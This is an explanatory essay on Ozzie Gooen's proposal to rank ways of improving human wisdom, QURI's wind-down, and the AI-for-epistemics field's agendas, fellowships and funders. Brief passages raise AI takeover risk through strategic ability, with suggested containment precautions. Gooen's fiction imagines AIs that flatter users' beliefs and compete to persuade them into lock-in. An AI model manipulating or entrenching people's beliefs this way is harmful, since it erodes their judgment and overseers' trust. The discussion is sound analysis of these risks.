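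His case against the fourth belief is hard to reconcile with his 2021 view that it is rare for people to know what to do and simply refuse to do it. In 2025 he wrote that bad major decisions often stem from conflicts of interest or ideological stubbornness more than from a lack of intelligence, and that someone has often already recommended the right course and been ignored. He guessed that a 20% improvement in a company's overall strategy might raise its profits by only 0.5%. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since stubbornness could count as a lack of wisdom. But if the later one is right, better analysis is less valuable than the 2021 proposal suggested, and getting people to act on it is more valuable.

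On LessWrong, a reader worried that strategic ability might be the last thing an AI needs before it can take over the world, and preferred more passive systems that would act as authorities on knowledge. Gooen found this "too clean". He expected models to improve at different parts of strategy over a long period, with limited effects, and guessed that a 10% better strategist would make an AI company perhaps 5% more effective per year. He also suggested precautions, such as limiting the systems to answering questions and giving them little power to act.

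Another reader stopped reading because the prose seemed machine-written. Gooen had disclosed using a model to edit it. He was disappointed by the downvotes and lack of attention.

### How would anyone know that the systems are good?

Commenting on the EA Forum copy of *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, Sanjay objected that strategic advice is hard to test, so people might never gain enough confidence to use it. Gooen agreed that it is hard to test but thought people should be equally suspicious of most human experts, many of whom would refuse to be tested. Among other standards, he expected good systems to have few hallucinations or logical inconsistencies, to be tested extensively for bias, and to forecast in many fields about as well as people on Metaculus who spend ten hours on each question.

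The forecasting standard is the easiest to check. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it doesn't. The score also depends on how hard the questions are, as Gooen noted in 2024. A perfect forecaster averages about 0.05 if the true probability of each event is 95%, but 0.24 if it is 60%. For a comparison between a model and a group of people to mean much, both therefore have to answer the same questions at the same time, with the same information. The events should also happen after the model's training, because otherwise its training data may include the answers.

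Gooen wrote in 2025 that AI forecasting had been surprisingly competent in some experiments, but he gave no scores and left the hard data for later. His standard of matching good human forecasters may also be too low in some fields. For example, superforecasters did badly in Todd's comparison of predictions about AI progress. A system that forecasts elections well might still be bad at dividing a budget among causes, since that also depends on what people value.

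Gooen also suggested a way to use forecasting on such questions. An AI or a person recommends a strategy now, and everyone agrees that the most trusted AI available in ten years will grade it. Forecasters then predict the grade. If they expect one strategy to get 70 points out of 100 and another 40, a funder can use those numbers today. Prioritization research would then make predictions that could be checked. But advice from 2025 would not be graded until 2035, and until then nobody could tell whether the forecasters predicted the grades well. The future AI would also have to weigh different benefits against one another.

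Less than three weeks after defending AI intellectuals, Gooen described how similar systems might make things worse. In *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, which he labeled speculative fiction, Gooen (2025) imagined people with different ideologies each relying on an AI that defends what they already believe. At first, betting between the groups rewards the more accurate systems. Later, the disagreements center on questions that are hard to test, and the AIs compete to persuade anyone still undecided. Eventually, people hand more and more decisions to their chosen system, in what Gooen calls "highly stable self-reinforcing feedback loops".

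Fiction is not evidence that this will happen, but the scenario conflicts with Gooen's earlier expectation that strategic choices would become more straightforward and converge as AI improved. If people choose the AI that agrees with them, cheaper and more capable AI could leave humanity as a whole less wise, even though each user feels better informed.

### What QURI built with models

QURI released Squiggle AI in January 2025 to automate writing Squiggle models. Gooen said he was impressed by how much basic prompting and supporting software improved a language model's results, though he was judging his own product. In December 2025 QURI announced RoastMyPost, which uses language models to evaluate blog posts and other writing. Two days later Gooen proposed "opinion fuzzing", or sampling many judgments from language models to reduce their variance and explore its sources.

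In 2026 his main project was LongtermWiki, a reference site on AI safety, effective altruism and their organizations, written entirely by Claude. Gooen put the cost at about $3 to $6 for a basic page and perhaps $10 to $30 for a better one. Each page has an importance rating. The site is meant to reflect roughly the median view among longtermists, so it is a convenient summary of their views but a poor check on whether those views are right.

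Gooen warned readers to be "a bit paranoid" about specifics and said that any percentage or grade without a citation might be Claude's guess. In one exchange he traced a figure of 36% to a report on the Giving Pledge, a promise by very rich people to give away at least half their wealth. In the passage he quoted, 8 of 22 deceased signers, or 36%, had kept the promise, and he took this as confirmation. But the passage also mentions one signer, Chuck Feeney, who gave away everything, and "the remaining 13", who gave less than half. The numbers add up to 22 only if Feeney is not among the eight, in which case nine signers, or 41%, kept the promise. The possible error is small and began in the report, but neither Claude nor Gooen seems to have caught it.

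Another 2026 project came closer to the original proposal. The Foresight Institute lists it as "LLM Evaluation of Longtermist Strategy & Prioritization Documents", under its program on AI for science and epistemics. It deals with prioritization research that other people have already written. A model that could reliably find weak arguments in such documents would mean less work for researchers, but someone would still have to compare the intervention areas.

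### QURI winds down

On 19 June 2026, Gooen (2026) announced in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* that the institute would stop developing new software and doing new research. He gave three reasons: he felt particularly constrained by how much computing power QURI could afford, he was more concerned that advanced AI might arrive soon, and Google DeepMind had offered him a job in AI safety. After a lot of deliberation, he decided the job had a higher expected value for him than continuing QURI. He thought he was unlikely to return full-time.

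The decision fits his 2021 concession that such work matters less if AGI is close. But he was choosing between two jobs for himself, not judging the whole field, and he wrote that he was still excited about work on epistemics.

QURI had always been small, and for the last year Gooen had been most of its staff. It had published more than 90 Forum posts in about seven years. Gooen said that raising money had never been trivial, even though QURI usually asked for much less than $1 million a year, and that most EA funders now focused on other areas. He had chosen not to turn Guesstimate and Squiggle into businesses because the market was small and he cared more about helping altruistic researchers than selling to companies. He also suspected that more powerful language models had weakened the case for a large company built around Squiggle.

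Guesstimate, Squiggle Hub and RoastMyPost will keep running, and QURI has enough committed funding for at least four years of basic maintenance. Gooen wrote that impactful researchers still use Guesstimate and Squiggle, but gave no user numbers or examples of decisions the tools had changed. A reader, Dawn Drescher, expressed interest in taking over QURI with about $1 million over two years. Gooen offered to help but was unsure what Drescher would gain by working inside QURI, since apart from the software it had little more than a simple brand and a small community that knew its history.

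## Has anyone carried out the program, and does AI for epistemics count?

Gooen's proposal could have led to three things: more work on the interventions themselves, comparisons among them, and an estimate of the whole field's value. He had asked for the last two. By 2026, other people had done plenty of work on a few of his 19 areas, mostly by building tools on language models. There were far fewer comparisons, and people had discussed the value of the whole field only in a few remarks in essays on other subjects.

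### A ranking that came first

The closest match to the comparison Gooen wanted is *Decreasing populism and improving democracy, evidence-based policy, and rationality* (Hillebrandt, 2021), which predates Gooen's proposal by three months. The post, which Hillebrandt linked under the proposal, reviewed what a philanthropist could fund in those fields and ranked rationality highest. Hillebrandt also ranked specific funding opportunities and put the Initiative on Global Markets first. This research center at the University of Chicago's business school regularly polls top economists on policy questions. He suggested that a donor pay to expand the poll, because basing economic policy on expert consensus "should be robustly positive".

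A poll of economists looks more like evidence-based policy than rationality, so the best project was apparently outside the best area, as the commenter who doubted the value of ranking areas would have expected. A project can also be more or less neglected than its area. In the comments on *Decreasing populism and improving democracy*, Hillebrandt acknowledged that economic policy is not very neglected, since political parties have strong opinions about issues such as trade. Polling economists could still be neglected, but someone who scored only whole areas might never have considered such a poll.

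The same comments show that even the direction of an effect can be hard to establish. A reader pointed out that one of the cited studies, according to its abstract, found that compulsory voting reduces support for populist parties. Hillebrandt checked the paper and still thought it argued the opposite.

This kind of ranking also faces a political objection. *Technocracy vs populism*, a Forum post, places policymaking on a spectrum from expert opinion to public opinion and argues that effective altruism clearly favors the experts. Its clearest example is an investigation into reducing populism, probably Hillebrandt's. Anyone who counts less populism as a benefit has already taken a side. Gooen's definition of wisdom and intelligence doesn't mention populism, but it includes accuracy on key beliefs, and someone has to decide which beliefs are accurate. If researchers use expert consensus to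 decide, the objection applies to them too.

### How AI for epistemics chooses its projects

Lukas Finnveden wrote two essays in 2024 that helped define AI for epistemics as a field. Both appear on the website of Forethought, an organization that studies the transition to advanced AI.

The first, Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), gives two reasons to start early. People will soon have to make difficult decisions about AI, which may cause problems before it is good enough to advise on them. Early choices may also be hard to reverse. An institution needs years to earn trust, and people whose judgment has become bad enough may not recognize a better source. People may also find it easier to agree on a method before they know which side it will favor. For example, two political parties might agree today to give weight to an AI's forecast of a tax cut's effects, but once the forecast is out,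 the party it embarrasses has a reason to attack the method.

Finnveden's two favorite projects were an organization that uses AI to investigate important questions and legislation against bad AI persuasion. He compared the organization to GiveWell, which many people trust because it publishes its reasoning in enough detail for others to check. He thought AI could let an organization do that kind of research on many more topics. Gooen had cited GiveWell as evidence that people can compare interventions, whereas Finnveden wanted to build something like it as an intervention. The two arguments overlap, but Finnveden's does not build on Gooen's proposal.

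Finnveden's second essay, *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024), has stricter criteria. He wanted to avoid work that AI companies already have strong reasons to do, such as making models better at long tasks, and work that more computing power will make obsolete. He favored projects that would impress AI companies and governments, so that they start investing in the field themselves. Generating and resolving forecasting questions automatically does well on these criteria, since more computing power yields more questions to train and test models on. A tool that only automates highly structured literature reviews is too narrow. The essay cites Gooen's 2024 post on forecasting with language models and mentions QURI, but does not cite the 2021 proposal.

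Finnveden also responded to the worry that faster progress can do harm. He wanted AI to improve at understanding the world (forecasting, policy, philosophy) relative to building new technology (coding, biological research, robots). He suspected, without being confident, that this would reduce the risk of accidents and misuse. Clancy's model of science, by contrast, treats all progress as speeding up together.

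The essay goes further than Gooen did on measurement, at least for forecasting. Finnveden imagined some AIs writing questions about tomorrow's news, others answering them, and others grading the answers the next day. This would produce enough data to train a model directly. For events 1 to 12 months away, there would be less data, but researchers could still have models try different ways of reasoning and keep the ones that produced the best forecasts. For events more than a year away, they would have to rely on methods that had worked for nearer events. Finnveden therefore wanted lessons that people can understand, such as whether arguments from analogy tend to work, rather than a 100,000-word prompt that works for reasons nobody can explain.

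A model trained only on data more than 30 years old would allow a direct test of long-range forecasting, but such models are hard to make. Publishers update old web pages, so an article with an early date can reveal what happened later. One research team avoided this problem by using only a few websites with reliable dates, which excluded most of the web.

A 2024 essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy defined wisdom as "thinking/planning which is good at avoiding large-scale errors". Unlike Gooen's definition, this one does not depend on a list of interventions. It is hard to measure because a large error may take decades to show and nobody sees the errors that people avoid. One entrant preferred to define wisdom as having good goals, both ultimate and intermediate, which would address the complaint in the comments on Gooen's post that very intelligent people can want terrible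 things. The competition shared the proposal's subject, but it asked for ideas about AI, not for a comparison with other ways to make people wiser.

### The agendas of 2026

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes 19 technologies, including software that highlights misleading rhetoric, a search box that returns forecasts as good as a superforecaster's, and an assistant that warns people when they are about to do something they might regret. Forethought thanks Gooen, among others, for input, but does not cite his proposal or rank the technologies. It mainly wants to help people imagine them and to encourage developers to build them.

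Six of the 19 technologies are for coordination, verification and privacy, such as automated negotiation and systems that monitor an agreement without revealing the parties' secrets. A fishing fleet could use an automated negotiator to agree on a quota and a monitoring system to check that everyone keeps to it. Gooen's definition left out bargaining and enforcement, so this agenda is broader in that respect, even though all its technologies rely on AI.

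Another Forethought article comes closer to a comparison. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* considers what will limit these tools as AI takes over more of the work of developing them. Two years earlier, the main limit had been the quality of the models. By the time of writing, many useful tools seemed possible that nobody had put enough effort into building. Forethought expects that effort to become cheap for anyone with enough computing power. The harder problems will then be getting people to trust the right tools and knowing whether the tools are right. It works through three applications:

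| Application | Can developers check the results? | Main worry | Useful work now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Mostly, by waiting for the events | Few serious ones until forecasts become influential enough to change events | Models that know nothing after a fixed date |
| Tracking misinformation | Only with editorial judgment | People come to depend on a tool that doesn't deserve their trust | Open tools that outsiders can audit, and early adoption |
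| Conceptual research, such as philosophy | Hardly, because people mistake a satisfying answer for a correct one | Tools become persuasive without becoming accurate | Training methods that there is some reason to think lead to the truth |

This comparison is useful to someone deciding what to build first. Forecasting looks easiest to improve safely, and philosophy looks most dangerous to automate carelessly. But it does not estimate how much good each application would do per dollar, or compare any of them with cleaner air or a rationality course.

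### Fellowships, grants and a hackathon

The largest single effort to build such tools may be the AI for Human Reasoning Fellowship. The Future of Life Foundation, an incubator for beneficial uses of AI, ran it from July to October 2025. Longterm Wiki's *AI for Human Reasoning Fellowship* reports that 30 fellows took part for 12 weeks, mostly in the San Francisco Bay Area, with stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 each. The stipends alone therefore came to between $750,000 and $1.5 million. Claude writes this wiki for Gooen, so these details warrant the caution he recommends.

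The fellows produced more than 25 projects. One team built a system that writes Community Notes, the corrections that users of the social network X can attach to misleading posts. The system wrote the first AI note to pass X's rating process, and people have viewed its notes more than 2.5 million times. According to the team's presentation, an early note cuts the sharing of a misleading post by 25% to 50%, while a late one has almost no effect. Speed is therefore the main reason to use AI. The team thought it would need $150,000 to $500,000 to expand to other platforms.

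Other projects have results that are harder to interpret. In a demonstration of Deliberation Markets, where participants submit arguments and language models turn them into a probability, a single argument moved the estimate from 32% to 65%. This shows that the system responds to arguments, but not that its forecasts are accurate. In a new version of Polis, a system for finding out what large groups think, more than 1,000 Americans cast over 90,000 votes on statements about AI. They largely agreed on deepfakes and privacy but split along party lines on how to regulate AI. The creator of Deep Future, a planning tool, says it compresses a week-long scenario workshop into 10 to 15 minutes. Nobody could rank these projects from such figures, because views, votes and hours saved have no common unit.

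Another fellowship project, DeliberationBench, has a better-defined standard. Its developers ran a randomized experiment with 4,000 people to see how language models change opinions. They compared the changes with those in deliberative polls, in which ordinary people discuss an issue at length before giving their views. Presumably, a model does less harm if it changes opinions the way a good discussion would. Researchers could run a similar test on a forecasting platform or a reasoning course, though it would measure only one part of wisdom.

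Someone from the foundation wrote in a comment on Forethought's newsletter that the foundation was considering more fellowships but was uncertain, and that several of the 2025 projects were continuing, some with its support.

The Cosmos Institute makes much smaller grants with the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech organization. Its *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* lists a second cohort of 24 people working on 20 projects, some on adjacent topics. Each winner gets $1,000 to $10,000 and 90 days to build a prototype. The projects include a search engine for counterarguments and a labeling tool that shows when a social media post differs from its source. The program chose this cohort from hundreds of applications for their "technical and moral vision", which is not a cost-effectiveness criterion. It had backed more than 100 projects by then.

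These grants are close to the experiment that a LessWrong reader proposed to Gooen instead of analysis. To learn from them which kinds of project improve reasoning, someone would have to test the prototypes on users after the 90 days, preferably using the same test for all of them.

Manifund's *AI for Epistemics Hackathon* describes an even cheaper way to start. About 40 people built 9 projects in 8 hours, and three winners shared $10,000. One speaker argued that models had become good and cheap enough to check every sentence of a document or analyze all news articles. The organizers included Finnveden's second essay in their reading material, so the essay did influence people's choices.

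The field is small enough that the same names recur. DeliberationBench received a place in the fellowship and a Cosmos grant. Ben Goldhaber directed the fellowship, helped prepare the hackathon and gave Forethought input on its design sketches. People who know one another this well can avoid duplicating work, but they may also overlook the same things when deciding what to build.

All of this is work on interventions, and it overlaps with several of Gooen's areas, including AI for research, forecasting, tools for thought, epistemic security and institutional decision making. It leaves out brain-computer interfaces, genetic modification, lifehacking and most of the cultural and political group, which may be the right choice if AI is advancing quickly. But Gooen wanted to find out what would improve human reasoning most, while people working on AI for epistemics began by asking how AI could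 improve it.

### What is the whole area worth?

Finnveden made one remark that comes close to an estimate. He wrote for Forethought that his probability of an AI takeover would more than halve if he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. He reasoned that the vast majority of powerful people don't want a takeover, so most of the risk comes from their underestimating it.

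Finnveden estimated how much improving people's beliefs would reduce the risk, but not how much any program would improve them, or at what cost. In the ITN framework, he estimated importance but not tractability. For example, suppose the risk is 10% if people's beliefs stay as they are and 4% if they become well calibrated. A program that makes good calibration 1 percentage point more likely would reduce the risk by 0.06 percentage points. If it makes good calibration only 0.01 percentage points more likely, the reduction would be a hundredth as large.

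Finnveden's reason is also open to question. The head of an AI company might estimate the risk correctly and still press on, because a competitor would otherwise get there first. Gooen and the commenter had the same disagreement about coordination, and Finnveden sides with Gooen.

In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, lists 16 cause areas, one of which is AI for better reasoning, decision-making and coordination. He doesn't rank them, but he argues that additional people would generally do more good in the neglected areas on the list than in technical AI safety or related governance. He adds that these areas cannot yet absorb many newcomers, and that his case is weak for anyone who thinks an AI takeover is very likely. He judges the neglected areas as a group, so it is unclear whether he would say the same of AI for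 better reasoning alone.

The competition entrant who defined wisdom as having good goals made a similar comparison. They thought work on wise AI was far more neglected than alignment (making AI do what people intend), possibly more tractable and perhaps as important. They gave no numbers, and they thought the biggest objection to their idea was that it might draw talent away from alignment.

MacAskill also wrote that "very few people, now, are actually focused on cause-prioritisation", meaning looking for new areas to work on. This supports Gooen's claim that little research of the kind he wanted exists, and suggests the shortage extends well beyond wisdom and intelligence.

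### What the funders decided

In the discussion about winding down QURI, Gooen wrote that the FTX Future Fund had been interested in this kind of work for a while, and that Coefficient Giving later had a forecasting fund, but that "both closed fairly quickly". The two closures have different implications. The topic page *Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute* records $200,000 from the Future Fund to QURI by June 2022. The Future Fund's money came from people behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November, so the fund's closure is not evidence about whether forecasting and epistemics were good uses of money.

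Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, announced a forecasting program in *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program* (2024). The program aimed to help decision-makers use forecasts and to produce accurate forecasts on important questions. Its staff were uncertain which types of project were most promising, so they planned to fund a variety. They therefore began without the kind of ranking Gooen had wanted, even within forecasting, which was only one of his areas.

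The separate fund closed on 30 March 2026, just over two years after the announcement, so Gooen is right that it closed quickly. Coefficient Giving gives no reason for the change in its notice, but says that it continues to make key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI.

How much money remains is less clear. One Forum commenter put the fund's grants in 2025 at $15.9 million. Another, who was glad to see it close, doubted that Coefficient's forecasting grants would fall below $5 million in 2026 or 2027. A fall to $5 million would still be a cut of more than two-thirds. The first commenter expected the remaining grants to be more useful, because they would have to meet the same standards as the other grants in each fund. When a forecasting project must compete with AI safety research for the same money, grantmakers do compare the two areas, though only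 one grant at a time.

Coefficient also closed its team for prioritizing among global catastrophic risks, such as engineered pandemics and misaligned AI. Gooen wrote that he had heard of its removal or restructuring in mid-2025 and was "a bit sad". He thought several large projects in this area would need a team, and he was unsure who else could do them.

The person who had led the team in its last year replied that, despite its name, the team had not really done cause prioritization as most people would understand it. The staff who ran each grant program already had broad responsibilities, with more expertise and better contacts than the prioritization team. The team ended up helping those staff with assorted projects and trying to improve how they evaluated grants. Coefficient's leaders concluded that the team was not on track to answer their most important strategic questions and that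 its members would be more useful elsewhere. The leaders were considering other approaches but had not chosen one.

A separate team that investigated fundamental questions about the future also wound down in the second half of 2025 because its members left for other jobs. Its former leader acknowledged that this left little dedicated research capacity on catastrophic risks, but said that grantmaking there still involves a lot of research.

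This account counts against Gooen's claim that comparing ways to advance wisdom would not be dramatically harder than comparing health programs. According to the former leader, a separate prioritization team works better in global health and wellbeing, where it can study new literatures and build quantitative models. The research Gooen proposed would have even less data than research on pandemics. But part of the trouble was that specialists already covered each catastrophic risk. No funder had specialists in all 19 of Gooen's areas, so an outside team might have had more to add there.

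When a reader asked whether the closure meant that Coefficient was now doing less prioritization, Gooen said he thought it was some evidence that ambitious approaches had become more limited. He also said he respected that others had different priorities.

Smaller funders had shown some interest. In 2024 a grantmaker at the EA Infrastructure Fund asked on the Forum whether the fund should pay for more work on epistemics within effective altruism, an area they thought was somewhat neglected. One consultant replied that money was the main obstacle, because organizations hesitate to spend it on advice about how they make decisions. A developer of forecasting tools wrote that their work had drawn little interest from the movement's large funders since FTX collapsed, and that many people doing similar work had moved to AI safety.

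MacAskill expects the rising value of AI companies to leave hundreds of people with very substantial sums to give away, totaling billions of dollars. Gooen thought it quite possible that donors connected with Anthropic would change the situation for work like his, but he had not seen it happen. He advised Dawn Drescher, who had expressed interest in taking over QURI, to understand the funding climate very well before starting an incubator, because it is easy to create organizations that then cannot find support.
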